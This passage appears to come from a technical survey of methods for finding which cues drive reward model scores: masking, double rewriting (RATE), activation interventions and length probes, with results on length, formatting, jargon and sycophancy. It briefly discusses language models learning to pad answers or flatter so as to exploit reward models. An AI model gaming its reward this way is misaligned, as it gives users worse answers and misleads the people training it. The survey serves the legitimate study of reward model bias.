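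A bigger problem is that length is a property of the whole answer, not of any single token. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per word and nothing else affects the score, so a 300-word answer scores 3. If the analyst masks words, the length stays the same and every version still scores 3, so every word gets zero credit. If the analyst deletes words instead, each word correctly gets 0.01 points, but a reward model that gave each word a little credit for its content would produce the same result.

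Flattery poses a different problem because it depends on both the prompt and the response. "You're right" is flattering if the user is wrong, but otherwise it is accurate. Deleting words can also create agreement, for example by turning "you are not right" into "you are right".

### Filling the gaps

Deleting or masking words also produces text that the model never saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain why this matters in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. If a trained model's output falls when a word is masked, the masking caused the fall. But people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's output on masked text may reflect something else.

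In one example, a developer trains a model to classify the sentiment of single words and explains its predictions by masking. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a single mask symbol. That input never appeared in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random initial weights and the training settings. The developer then measures every word's importance against this arbitrary output.

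Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging how two sentences are logically related. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and took the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the resulting text was. Accuracy fell least when they masked the tokens or switched off the model's attention to them. Deleting the tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than switching off attention did. Replacing them with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than masking did.

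Filling the gaps with words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising, because the filled-in text should read more naturally than text full of mask symbols. Accuracy is probably a poor measure here. If the missing word is "dreadful", the language model may fill in "wonderful". A classifier that then labels the review positive has classified an ordinary sentence correctly, but the experiment counts this as an error.

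As a remedy, Hase and colleagues train the model on both the original texts and copies with most of their tokens removed. This raised accuracy on the reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points on average. It is of little use for diagnosing a finished reward model, because retraining produces a different model. Masking may also work less well for reward models than it did for BERT. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to predict the next token have no learned symbol for missing information, so padding and zeros are unfamiliar to them.

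Filling a gap with likely words amounts to using the conditional value function on text. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use BERT to estimate how likely each word w is in the gap and average the model's outputs accordingly:

v(all words except the i-th) = Σ over w of P(w | the other words) × f(text with w in position i)

Their example is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers this to 0.890, so the comma appears to matter. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457. BERT assigns "not" a lower probability in that position than "a" (0.002 against 0.009), so "not" gets less weight. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*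 (2020) also combines removal with a language model, because deletion can leave ungrammatical text.

Kim and colleagues checked their attributions against human ratings of individual words. Across 500 explanations, their method gave words that raters had marked as neutral an average attribution of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when padding replaced the word. In another test, they replaced the highest-ranked words and measured how fast the prediction fell. Their method also did better on this test, but BERT chose the replacements, which favours a method that relies on BERT.

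The conditional method has the same weakness with words as with tables. Suppose a reward model marks down refusals but ignores the word "unfortunately". When the rest of an answer is hidden, the language model fills in a refusal more often if it sees "unfortunately". This lowers the expected score, so the word gets a negative attribution even though the reward model ignores it. The filling model also needs checking, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes. Cao and colleagues write that they would ideally sample the missing parts from the language model in training, but in practice they use empty spaces.

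### Rewriting a whole response

Length and sentiment are properties of a whole response, so Reber and colleagues use a language model to rewrite each response with the attribute flipped. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), is meant to estimate the attribute's treatment effect instead of the observational difference.

The analyst first labels each response as having the attribute (W = 1) or lacking it (W = 0). GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then rewrites it with an instruction such as to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Write Re(y, w) for the rewrite of y that should have attribute value w. The obvious estimate for one response compares it with its rewrite:

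- if y has the attribute: r(q, y) − r(q, Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks it: r(q, Re(y, 1)) − r(q, y)

However, GPT-4o does not follow the last part of the instruction. It nearly always corrects typos and tends to tidy the formatting, so the comparison mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of these changes. Reber and colleagues detected this by rewriting responses twice, which restored their original sentiment. If only sentiment had changed, the scores should have returned to their original distribution, but they did not.

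RATE corrects for this by never comparing an original with a rewrite. It compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite:

- if y has the attribute: r(q, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(q, Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks it: r(q, Re(y, 1)) − r(q, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

GPT-4o has tidied both rewritten texts, so the effect of tidying should cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. In one published sample, an untidy short reply about the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134 with ArmoRM, an open reward model. The longer rewrite scored 0.174, and the version shortened again scored 0.163. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite gives an estimated length effect of 0.040 points, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0.010.

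Averaging these differences over all responses gives the estimated treatment effect. Reber and colleagues also average separately over the responses that originally had the attribute and those that lacked it, and the two results can differ a lot. If a reward model rewards length only up to 400 words, cutting an 800-word answer to 500 words doesn't change its score, but expanding a 200-word answer to 500 raises it. Developers who worry about padding would want the average over the short responses. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews and then rewriting the rewrites cost only about $60.

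### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They describe a response by the target attribute W, the properties Z that rewriting never changes, such as topic, and the properties ξ that rewriting may change, such as typos.

Their first assumption is that rewriting replaces ξ with a random draw from one fixed distribution, whichever way the attribute is flipped. The other is that the altered properties add to the score without interacting with anything else:

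r = g(W, Z) + h(ξ)

Both parts may also depend on the prompt. Now take a response that has the attribute, and let ξ′ and ξ″ be the altered properties after one and two rewrites. The expected difference is

g(1, Z) + E[h(ξ″)] − g(0, Z) − E[h(ξ′)] = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z)

The two h terms cancel because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution. This leaves the treatment effect, since a perfect counterfactual pair would share the same ξ, and the contribution of ξ would cancel there too.

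The first assumption is hard to satisfy for length. Suppose a reward model gives one point per fact and ignores length, and GPT-4o adds two facts when it lengthens an answer and removes two when it shortens one. The longer text in every pair then has two more facts, so RATE estimates that length is worth 2 points. Further rewriting can't remove this error because it depends on the direction of the rewrite. One could reasonably measure the combined effect of length and facts, on the grounds that longer answers normally contain more facts, but this isn't the effect of padding.

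Another published sample shows a different failure, in which the second rewrite added a complaint that the original never contained. The dataset labelled a reply as negative in sentiment although it called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup. GPT-4o made the reply more positive and then, when rewriting that version as negative, called bouillabaisse a disappointing example. The original scored 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051. The single-rewrite estimate for this reply is 0.002, but RATE's is 0.052 because of the added complaint. Reber and colleagues warn that sentiment is poorly defined for neutral text. They look for such cases by reading samples, and they acknowledge that judging rewrite quality is ultimately subjective.

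The second assumption fails when the attribute's effect on the reward depends on something else the rewriter changes. Suppose a reward model adds one point for a confident tone, but only in responses without typos, and half of the responses have typos. The average effect of confidence is then half a point. GPT-4o fixes all the typos when it rewrites, so RATE compares only typo-free texts and estimates the effect as one point. That estimate is correct for polished output from a language model, but too high for the responses in the dataset. Interactions with properties that rewriting doesn't change, such as the topic, don't bias the estimate.

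The two assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that the approach can work, so experiments have to justify using it.

### Two tests with nearly known answers

For their first test, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, and varied the share of misspelt words. They then scored the reviews with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3 that penalises typos. The true effect of the opening letter should be about zero regardless of the number of typos.

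One sample with typos in 30% of its words started with a vowel and scored −7.6. The first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, so it estimates an effect of zero.

A simplified case shows the size of the error. If typos always lower the reward by 2 points and half of the reviews start with a vowel, the observational difference is −2. The single-rewrite estimate is −2 for the reviews with typos and 0 for the clean ones, so it averages −1. RATE's estimate is 0, because both texts it compares are clean.

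The second test was the one with the sentiment classifier described earlier, which also included the single-rewrite estimator.

| Test | Observational difference | One rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening vowel, as typos increase | increasingly negative | increasingly negative | near zero |
| Length, as its correlation with sentiment rises | changes strongly | near zero, but increasingly negative | near zero throughout |

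These results are good evidence that the second rewrite removes errors from changes such as typo correction. They are weaker evidence about length's effect on a reward model's scores. The true effect was about zero in both tests, so neither shows how accurately RATE measures a nonzero effect. In a third test, Reber and colleagues varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity and estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. This effect should be positive, and the estimate stayed nearly constant, but the correct value is unknown.

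A stable estimate can also be wrong. In the example with the added facts, RATE would attribute 2 points to length in every dataset, whatever its correlations, because the error comes from the rewriter. A classifier that responds only to sentiment can't reveal this error, since extra details about a film need not change how positive a review is. A better test would use a scorer known to count facts and ignore length, which would show how much content the rewriter adds along with the extra words.

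An analyst can also try to prevent unwanted changes instead of cancelling them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes two responses and has a language model quote the passages that show the suspected behaviour. The editing model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little as possible outside those passages. This suits behaviours found in specific passages, such as a flattering opening sentence, but not properties of the whole response, such as length.

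### Changing activations

A third option is to change the reward model's activations instead of the text. An activation is the number that a neuron, a single unit of the network, produces for a given input. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, look for neurons that track style cues and hold their activations at fixed values. They mainly aim to make the scores less biased, but the change in the scores is also evidence about what the reward model uses.

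One method of changing activations targets five cues: length in characters, number of paragraph breaks, overlap with the words of the prompt, exclamation marks, and bold text. It computes the rank correlation between each cue and each neuron's activation at the end of the response, using 500 examples. For each cue, it selects the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations. When the reward model scores a response, the method replaces every selected neuron's activation with that neuron's median.

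The reasoning comes from mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect according to the path it takes. Write r(x, m) for the score of prompt and response x when the selected neurons have activations m, and m(x) for the activations that x would normally produce. The ordinary difference between two responses is the total effect:

r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

The controlled direct effect is the difference when the neurons have the same fixed activations m* for both:

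r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

Suppose the score is the sum of a part for content and a part that passes through the selected neurons. A long, mediocre answer gets 1 + 3 = 4 points, and a short, better one gets 2 + 1 = 3, so the total effect is +1 in favour of the long answer. If the neurons are fixed to contribute 2 points to both, the scores are 3 and 4, and the controlled direct effect is −1. Any fixed value gives the same difference in a simple sum like this, but in a real network the neurons may interact with the rest, so the result can depend on the chosen value m*. Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero, and giving the first response the activations of the second, which yields the natural direct effect. Using medians worked best on reward model benchmarks.

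In one of their examples, the question is why leaves change colour in autumn. FsfairX scored a long, nicely formatted answer that invented an "autumn hormone" slightly higher (−3.031) than a short, correct one (−3.047). With the neurons fixed, it scored the correct answer higher (−3.063, against −3.125 for the invented one).

The cause in this analysis is the whole response, and the direct effect is the part of the preference that does not pass through the selected neurons. The two results differ by 0.078 points, which is the amount that depended on those neurons. Whether those points came from length or formatting depends on what the neurons represent, so the analysis does not by itself measure how much those attributes mattered.

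Shinoda and colleagues intervene on neurons, but they select those neurons by correlation, which brings back the problem with observational measures. Suppose a reward model scores only quality, like model A, and quality and length have a correlation of 0.8. A neuron that tracks quality perfectly will then correlate strongly with length and may well be selected. Fixing its activation would change the scores a great deal, and the model would appear to depend on length.

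The results were also uneven. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, FsfairX chose correctly in 95.1% of pairs when the better response was longer and in 77.9% when it was shorter. After the intervention these figures were 95.3% and 78.0%, so the gap barely changed. A crude penalty on length narrowed it, with figures of 93.5% and 85.1%. GRM, a smaller reward model, had only a tiny gap before the intervention.

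Shinoda and colleagues then used both reward models to pick the best and the worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. With GRM, the intervention reduced the share of pairs in which the best answer was longer than the worst from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share in which it had more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9%. With FsfairX, the share for length went from 63.2% to 63.4%. The results probably differed because the tuning procedure selected about 21,500 neurons in GRM, or 1.7% of the total, but only 1,900 in FsfairX, or 0.085%. A small change after an intervention like this therefore doesn't show that a reward model doesn't rely on the cue, since the information may travel through other neurons.

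Other researchers work with directions, which combine many neurons. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) removes a length direction found by comparing concise and verbose answers to the same questions. *SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains one coordinate to track natural differences in length, and uses lengthening and shortening rewrites to establish whether higher values mean longer or shorter text. Natural differences in length still determine much of what the coordinate picks up.

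Changing activations can also take a model off-distribution. For example, fixing thousands of neurons at their medians can produce a combination of activations that no text would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range. It also constructed examples in which the altered activations switch on a normally inactive pathway, so the output changes as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason. According to the literature review in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice.

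*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks whether altered activations are unlike ordinary ones. It records the mean and covariance of each component's activations on ordinary responses and flags an altered activation more than 2 units from the mean, using a distance that accounts for the covariance. A flagged change counts as harmful if it shifts the score by at least a tenth of the original difference between the two responses. The threshold of 2 looks too strict for large components, because in d dimensions even ordinary activations typically lie about √d units from the mean. The size of the shift is also an imperfect guide to harm, since a real dependence on length could produce a large one. Another check would be to apply the same intervention to a response and its rewrite. If the selected neurons encode length and little else, holding them fixed should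 remove most of the score difference between a long and a short version of the same answer, while leaving the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer of equal length largely intact.

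## Length: where the two kinds of evidence disagree

Researchers have studied length more than any other cue. Some compare the scores of long and short responses that already exist, and others rewrite responses to change their length. For several widely used reward models, the two methods give different estimates of how much length affects the score, and sometimes opposite results on whether it raises or lowers the score.

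### How length became the standard example

Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of their three datasets. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set. They also retrained the reward models after removing pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred about equally often.

| Training data | Longer response wins | Correlation of length and score | After balancing |
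|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, human judgments | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Synthetic conversations | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The preference data favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores closely tracked length. Singhal and colleagues found that, throughout training, the models gave the two responses in most pairs nearly equal scores. The few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response.

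They also measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning remained among responses of similar length, by sorting responses into 20-token length ranges and comparing average scores before and after training within each range. Only 2% of the gain on web questions came from higher scores at the same length, compared with 27% for the conversations and 53% for the technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded responses for approaching a target length, and the language model trained with this rule did about as well. On web questions it beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the learned reward model. Simulated annotators judged these comparisons, and they may favour length too.

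Length has since become the standard example of a spurious cue, and Shinoda and colleagues still listed it first among reward model biases in 2026. But the correlations in the table are observational, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate, since longer answers may be more informative. The results from the synthetic conversations are also hard to explain as a direct effect of length. After balancing, length no longer predicted which response won, yet its correlation with the score barely fell. The reward model may instead have learned to reward something that long responses have more of, such as detail.

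### Small effects from rewriting

Reber and colleagues applied RATE, their double-rewrite method, to some of the leading reward models of 2024. They measured the effect of length on film reviews from IMDB and on answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations for non-experts. They measured the effects of complexity and helpfulness on HelpSteer, in which people rated each response on both. They reported each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

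For length, complexity and helpfulness, the observational difference was much larger than RATE's estimate of the treatment effect. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact of bias in naive evaluations".

Eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, published with their ArmoRM scores, illustrate how this happens, though they are far too few to measure the effect of length itself. The four long answers scored 0.014 points higher on average than the four short ones, or about half a standard deviation. RATE's estimate of the effect from the same answers is 0.002 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Lengthening the four short answers raised their scores by 0.029 points on average, but shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004. Most of the gain therefore came from other changes GPT-4o made while rewriting, such as tidying the text.

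The result for helpfulness matters as much as the one for length, because helpfulness is what these models are supposed to reward. A developer who compared helpful and unhelpful responses would overestimate how much the models reward helpfulness. For sentiment, by contrast, the observational difference was smaller than the treatment effect, so other properties of the texts must have partly hidden the effect.

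Reber and colleagues also compared FsfairX with a reward model that the company NCSOFT developed to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including length. RATE's estimates suggest that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appears, and that the new model may have begun to penalise complexity. Correcting a correlation could plausibly have this side effect. If FsfairX depended only weakly on length, there was little dependence to remove, and the correction could instead have changed how the model scores properties that usually accompany length.

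The small effects call for caution because the two methods can measure different changes in length. The observational difference compares responses that were already long or short, while RATE's estimate depends on how much GPT-4o lengthens or shortens each response. Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 words, and long and short responses average 300 and 100 words. The observational difference is 2 points. If GPT-4o changes each response by only 50 words, RATE's estimate is 0.5 points, although the reward model depends on length just as much. Dividing each result by its own difference in words would make the two comparable.

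The extra words also have some content. Useful facts would inflate RATE's estimates, so they can't explain why the estimates are small. Empty padding could explain it if a reward model lowers the score for padding but raises it somewhat for length, because the two effects would partly cancel.

### A penalty on verbose answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mathematics suits a test of length because a solution can get much longer and still be correct. They had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same language model rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer, adding explanation and context but keeping the same answer. These verbose versions averaged 477 words.

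A reward model passes on a problem if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. Fein and colleagues allow scores to depend on length, but verbosity should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer, so the pass rate should be the same for concise and verbose solutions. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between length and score in a different test, on RewardBench2, a benchmark that covers safety, reasoning and chat.

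| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Change in points | Correlation on RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.465 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.296 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.369 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.267 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than guessing when the solutions had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct one when it was much longer. It was almost certainly responding to length, but the experiment didn't include the verbose incorrect solutions needed to confirm this. The four newer models did the opposite. When the correct solution was verbose, AllenAI's model preferred the shorter, wrong one for 44% of the problems. The developers of these models had curated the training data to remove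 a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far.

The experiment has no second rewrite like RATE's, so any other change the rewriter made counts as an effect of verbosity. For example, if the rewriter introduced a mistake while expanding a solution, that solution would deserve a lower score. The case tested is also extreme, since few people want a 477-word answer to a school arithmetic problem.

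Even so, all four newer models penalize verbose solutions while their scores correlate positively with length. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time, lost 7.5 points on verbose solutions and had a correlation of 0.267. This matches model C, which subtracts points for length but still gives long responses higher scores because they tend to be better.

The contrast is only suggestive because the two figures come from different data. A reward model could penalise long mathematics solutions but reward long chat responses, in which case both figures would correctly describe its direct response to length. The RewardBench2 correlation also pools responses to different prompts, so it partly reflects which prompts call for long answers and which get high scores.

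In the same study, Fein and colleagues also scored 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Across the five reward models, the average size of the correlation was 0.316 when they pooled all the responses, but only 0.10 within prompts. For AllenAI's model, the correlation within prompts was slightly negative, at −0.061.

They did the same with 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems, which gives a closer comparison with the rewriting experiment. Within problems, the correlation was 0.297 for DeBERTa but between −0.024 and 0.030 for the four newer models. From these correlations alone, a developer would conclude that the newer models ignore length in mathematics, and would miss the drop on verbose solutions. Perhaps longer solutions were also better, which would hide a penalty, or perhaps the penalty only starts at lengths that ordinary solutions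 rarely reach. The correlations can't distinguish these explanations.

### Removing the length direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the dependence from inside each reward model. For every response, they recorded the activations h in the final layer at the last token, just before the reward model turns them into a score. They averaged these activations over the verbose correct solutions and over the concise correct ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

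p = ( mean h of verbose − mean h of concise ) / ‖ mean h of verbose − mean h of concise ‖

This direction p is the probe. To correct a score, they subtract the part of h that points along p:

h′ = h − (p·h) p

If the last step from activations to score is linear, r = w·h + constant, the corrected score is

r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h)

Here w·p is the number of points the reward model adds for each unit of h along the verbose direction. If the model rewards verbosity, w·p is positive and the correction takes points away from verbose answers, and if it penalises verbosity, w·p is negative and the correction gives the points back. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which kind of model they have. For example, with w·p = −0.5, a verbose answer with p·h = 3 had lost 1.5 points and a concise answer with p·h = 1 had lost 0.5, so the correction removes the verbose answer's one-point disadvantage.

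On the mathematics problems, the correction raised AllenAI's pass rate on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%. Skywork-Llama-8B's rose only slightly, from 67.7% to 69.8%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is about the same as its rate on concise solutions. Pass rates on concise solutions changed by less than one percentage point for all the newer models.

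The correction also worked on RewardBench2, although the probe data came only from mathematics. DeBERTa's correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067. This drop is much better evidence of a dependence on verbosity than the original correlation was, because the concise and verbose solutions in the probe data answered the same questions correctly, so the direction could not have come from a difference in correctness. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

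For the newer models, the correlation rose instead. AllenAI's rose from 0.369 to 0.441, while the three Skywork models had smaller rises with overlapping uncertainty intervals. Removing a length penalty would be expected to raise the correlation, although anyone using the correlation to measure length bias would conclude that the correction had made the bias worse. For example, when length and quality are correlated at 0.8, Model C's scores have a correlation of 0.61 with length. Without its length penalty, that correlation would be 0.8.

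The probe captures everything that changed between the concise and verbose solutions, including the added explanation, so it doesn't measure word count alone. One direction may also not hold all the information about length. In a separate check, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell verbose activations from concise ones, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.770 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), so the model still had information about length that it could use.

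### What changes when an answer gets longer

A writer can lengthen an answer by padding it, explaining the same points more fully, or adding new points. Only padding comes close to changing length alone, and even padding makes an answer more repetitive.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate these effects by treating an answer's quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question, so repeating a sentence adds nothing. Fein and colleagues call information mass "information density".

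Hu and colleagues studied GPT-4 as a judge of pairs of answers, not reward models. They had GPT-4 compare its own ordinary answers with variants, so a variant of equal quality should win 50% of the time. An answer pasted three times in a row won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly, although they contained about as much information as the ordinary ones. When the instructions asked for more or less coverage of the topic, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the judge mainly through information.

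The results fit that conclusion, but they don't rule out a direct preference for length. Suppose a judge adds one point for the tripled answer's extra length and subtracts two for its repetition. The tripled answer would lose even though the judge favours length. Ruling this out would require a longer answer that adds no information and is no less desirable, and such an answer is hard to imagine.

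If reward models work in the same way, the effect of length with "everything else" fixed is ambiguous, because "everything else" may or may not include the information in the answer. A developer who worries that a language model will learn to pad its answers should hold information fixed. Someone who wants to know how scores respond to a request for fuller answers should let it vary, since fuller answers are supposed to contain more information.

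Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, build one set of counterfactual pairs for length and another for content. In content-fixed pairs, the length changes and the meaning stays the same. GPT-4o-mini makes these edits by adding or deleting filler, repeating or pruning sentences, paraphrasing, and changing the format. In length-fixed pairs, the content changes and the length stays roughly the same, as when the model replaces a correct detail with a wrong one. A good reward model should give nearly equal scores within content-fixed pairs and different scores within length-fixed pairs. Both tests are needed because a model that gave every response the same score would pass the content-fixed test.

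They use the content-fixed pairs to look for preference flips. Suppose a reward model scores a 400-word answer A above a 150-word answer B. The editor shortens A to about 150 words without changing its meaning. If B now scores higher than the shortened A, the preference has flipped, and the original preference apparently depended on length. They also lengthen B and compare it with A. If the preference flips in more than half of these comparisons, they count the pair as length-biased.

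With OpenLLaMA-3B as the reward model, this happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%. The figure doesn't apply to preference data in general, because Kim, Oh and Lee selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. Flips can also have other causes. If the editor tidies an answer while rewriting it, that would raise the answer's score. This encourages flips when the editor rewrites B but prevents them when it rewrites A, so the majority rule gives some protection. Lost content is a bigger concern, because it is difficult to cut an answer by more than half without losing anything, and if the shortened A has lost a useful point, it deserves a lower score. A classifier checked that the rewrites kept the meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of the content-fixed pairs, so either nearly every rewrite was good or the check was lenient.

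Retraining on the counterfactual pairs removed the preference for long answers. Kim, Oh and Lee tested an existing reward model on human comparisons in which the preferred response was much shorter. Its accuracy rose from 25% before retraining to 49% after. Guessing would score 50%, so the original model was clearly favouring longer responses, and the retrained model had stopped doing so without learning to recognise the better response. A language model trained against the new scores wrote answers little more than half as long as those from a model trained against the old scores. Its win rate against a reference model was still higher, at 33% compared with 28%, which suggests that much of the lost text had been of little use.

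### Which claims about length hold up

The evidence that DeBERTa relies on length is strong. Its scores rise with length on ordinary responses, even among responses to the same prompt, and they rise when someone makes a correct solution more verbose. Removing a single verbosity direction eliminates nearly all of the correlation between length and score on unrelated text.

In the rewriting experiment, the newer models gave lower scores to very verbose solutions to school mathematics problems, sometimes low enough that a wrong answer scored higher. This result doesn't show how they score long essays or long pieces of advice. On RewardBench2, longer responses tend to get higher scores from these models. That correlation helps describe the benchmark, but it is weak evidence that adding words would raise a score.

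Reber and colleagues' suggestion that length bias is mostly an artifact also applies only to the kind of models they tested. They did not test rewritten responses on the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023. Reward and length correlated at 0.55 to 0.72 within prompts for those models, so differences between prompts can't explain the correlations. The models may well have rewarded length directly, but they may also have rewarded detail, and the published correlations fit either explanation.

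*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) makes a related point about the regression coefficients that developers use to measure and subtract a length bias. Each coefficient depends on the feature list and the response set as well as the reward model, so subtracting it removes only the part of the reward that length predicts on that set.

They also show that a length penalty can do harm. They trained a small language model on rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, with and without a penalty for each token. Without the penalty, the language model's expressed confidence and its accuracy on factual questions stayed at their starting levels. With it, the answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less often correct. Skywork-Llama-8B is the same reward model whose scores had a correlation of 0.267 with length, even though it already gave lower scores to verbose solutions.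 A developer who took that correlation to mean that the model rewards length might have added such a penalty.

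## Style and sycophancy: when is dependence on a cue spurious?

Suppose a developer knows that turning an answer into a bulleted list raises its score by half a point. Neither interventional nor conditional attribution can determine whether the increase is a fault, because that requires a standard for what the score ought to do. Researchers have tried several standards, including people's votes, correct answers to factual questions, and written principles, and a cue can be spurious under one but not another.

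### Five cues put to a vote

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took people's preferences as the standard. They studied length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones), using 100 questions for each cue. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is plainly worse.

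GPT-4o answered each question, and the researchers used RATE's double rewriting to turn each answer into a counterfactual pair, one version with the cue and one without. Three people chose the version they preferred or called a tie, and the majority decided. Online workers judged the pairs for four of the cues. The vagueness pairs required expertise, so the researchers judged them, but their judgments are weaker evidence because they knew what they were testing.

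They report two measures:

Skew = share of pairs in which r(q, version with the cue) > r(q, version without it)

Miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions

Skew measures how often the response with the cue wins, but not by how much. A reward model that added 0.01 points for every list could have a skew of 100%, although the treatment effect would be tiny and almost any difference in quality would outweigh it. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the skew people show on the same pairs as the ideal, rather than 50%.

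They tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preference data, and averaged the results.

| Cue | Reward models choose the version with the cue | People choose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | about 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
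| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | about 41% |

Structure has by far the largest skew but the smallest miscalibration, because people liked lists just as much as the reward models did. The reward models were on average close to indifferent to jargon, which is a fault by this standard because people rejected the technical version about four times in five. A developer who ranked cues by effect size would start with lists and might never get to jargon.

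Miscalibration is harder to interpret than it looks. If a reward model chooses the version with the cue in a share s of pairs, people choose it in a share h, and the two sets of choices are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree in a share

s(1 − h) + (1 − s)h

For structure, the formula gives a miscalibration of 19% for a reward model that favours lists equally often but at random, so the reported 15% is only slightly better. The low figure mostly reflects a shared preference for lists and is little evidence of whether the reward models can identify which answers suit a list. For jargon, the formula gives 49%, so a miscalibration just over 50% is about what unrelated choices would produce.

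The human votes were also noisy. On average, 85.7% of votes agreed with the majority for vagueness, but only 74.1% did for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three people voting at random would average 75%, or a little less if some of them called ties. The majority vote on any single length or sycophancy pair may therefore be mostly chance, and so may some of the miscalibration. The human skew is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs. For length, its margin of error is about ten points either way, and even allowing for that, people clearly disfavored the longer version.

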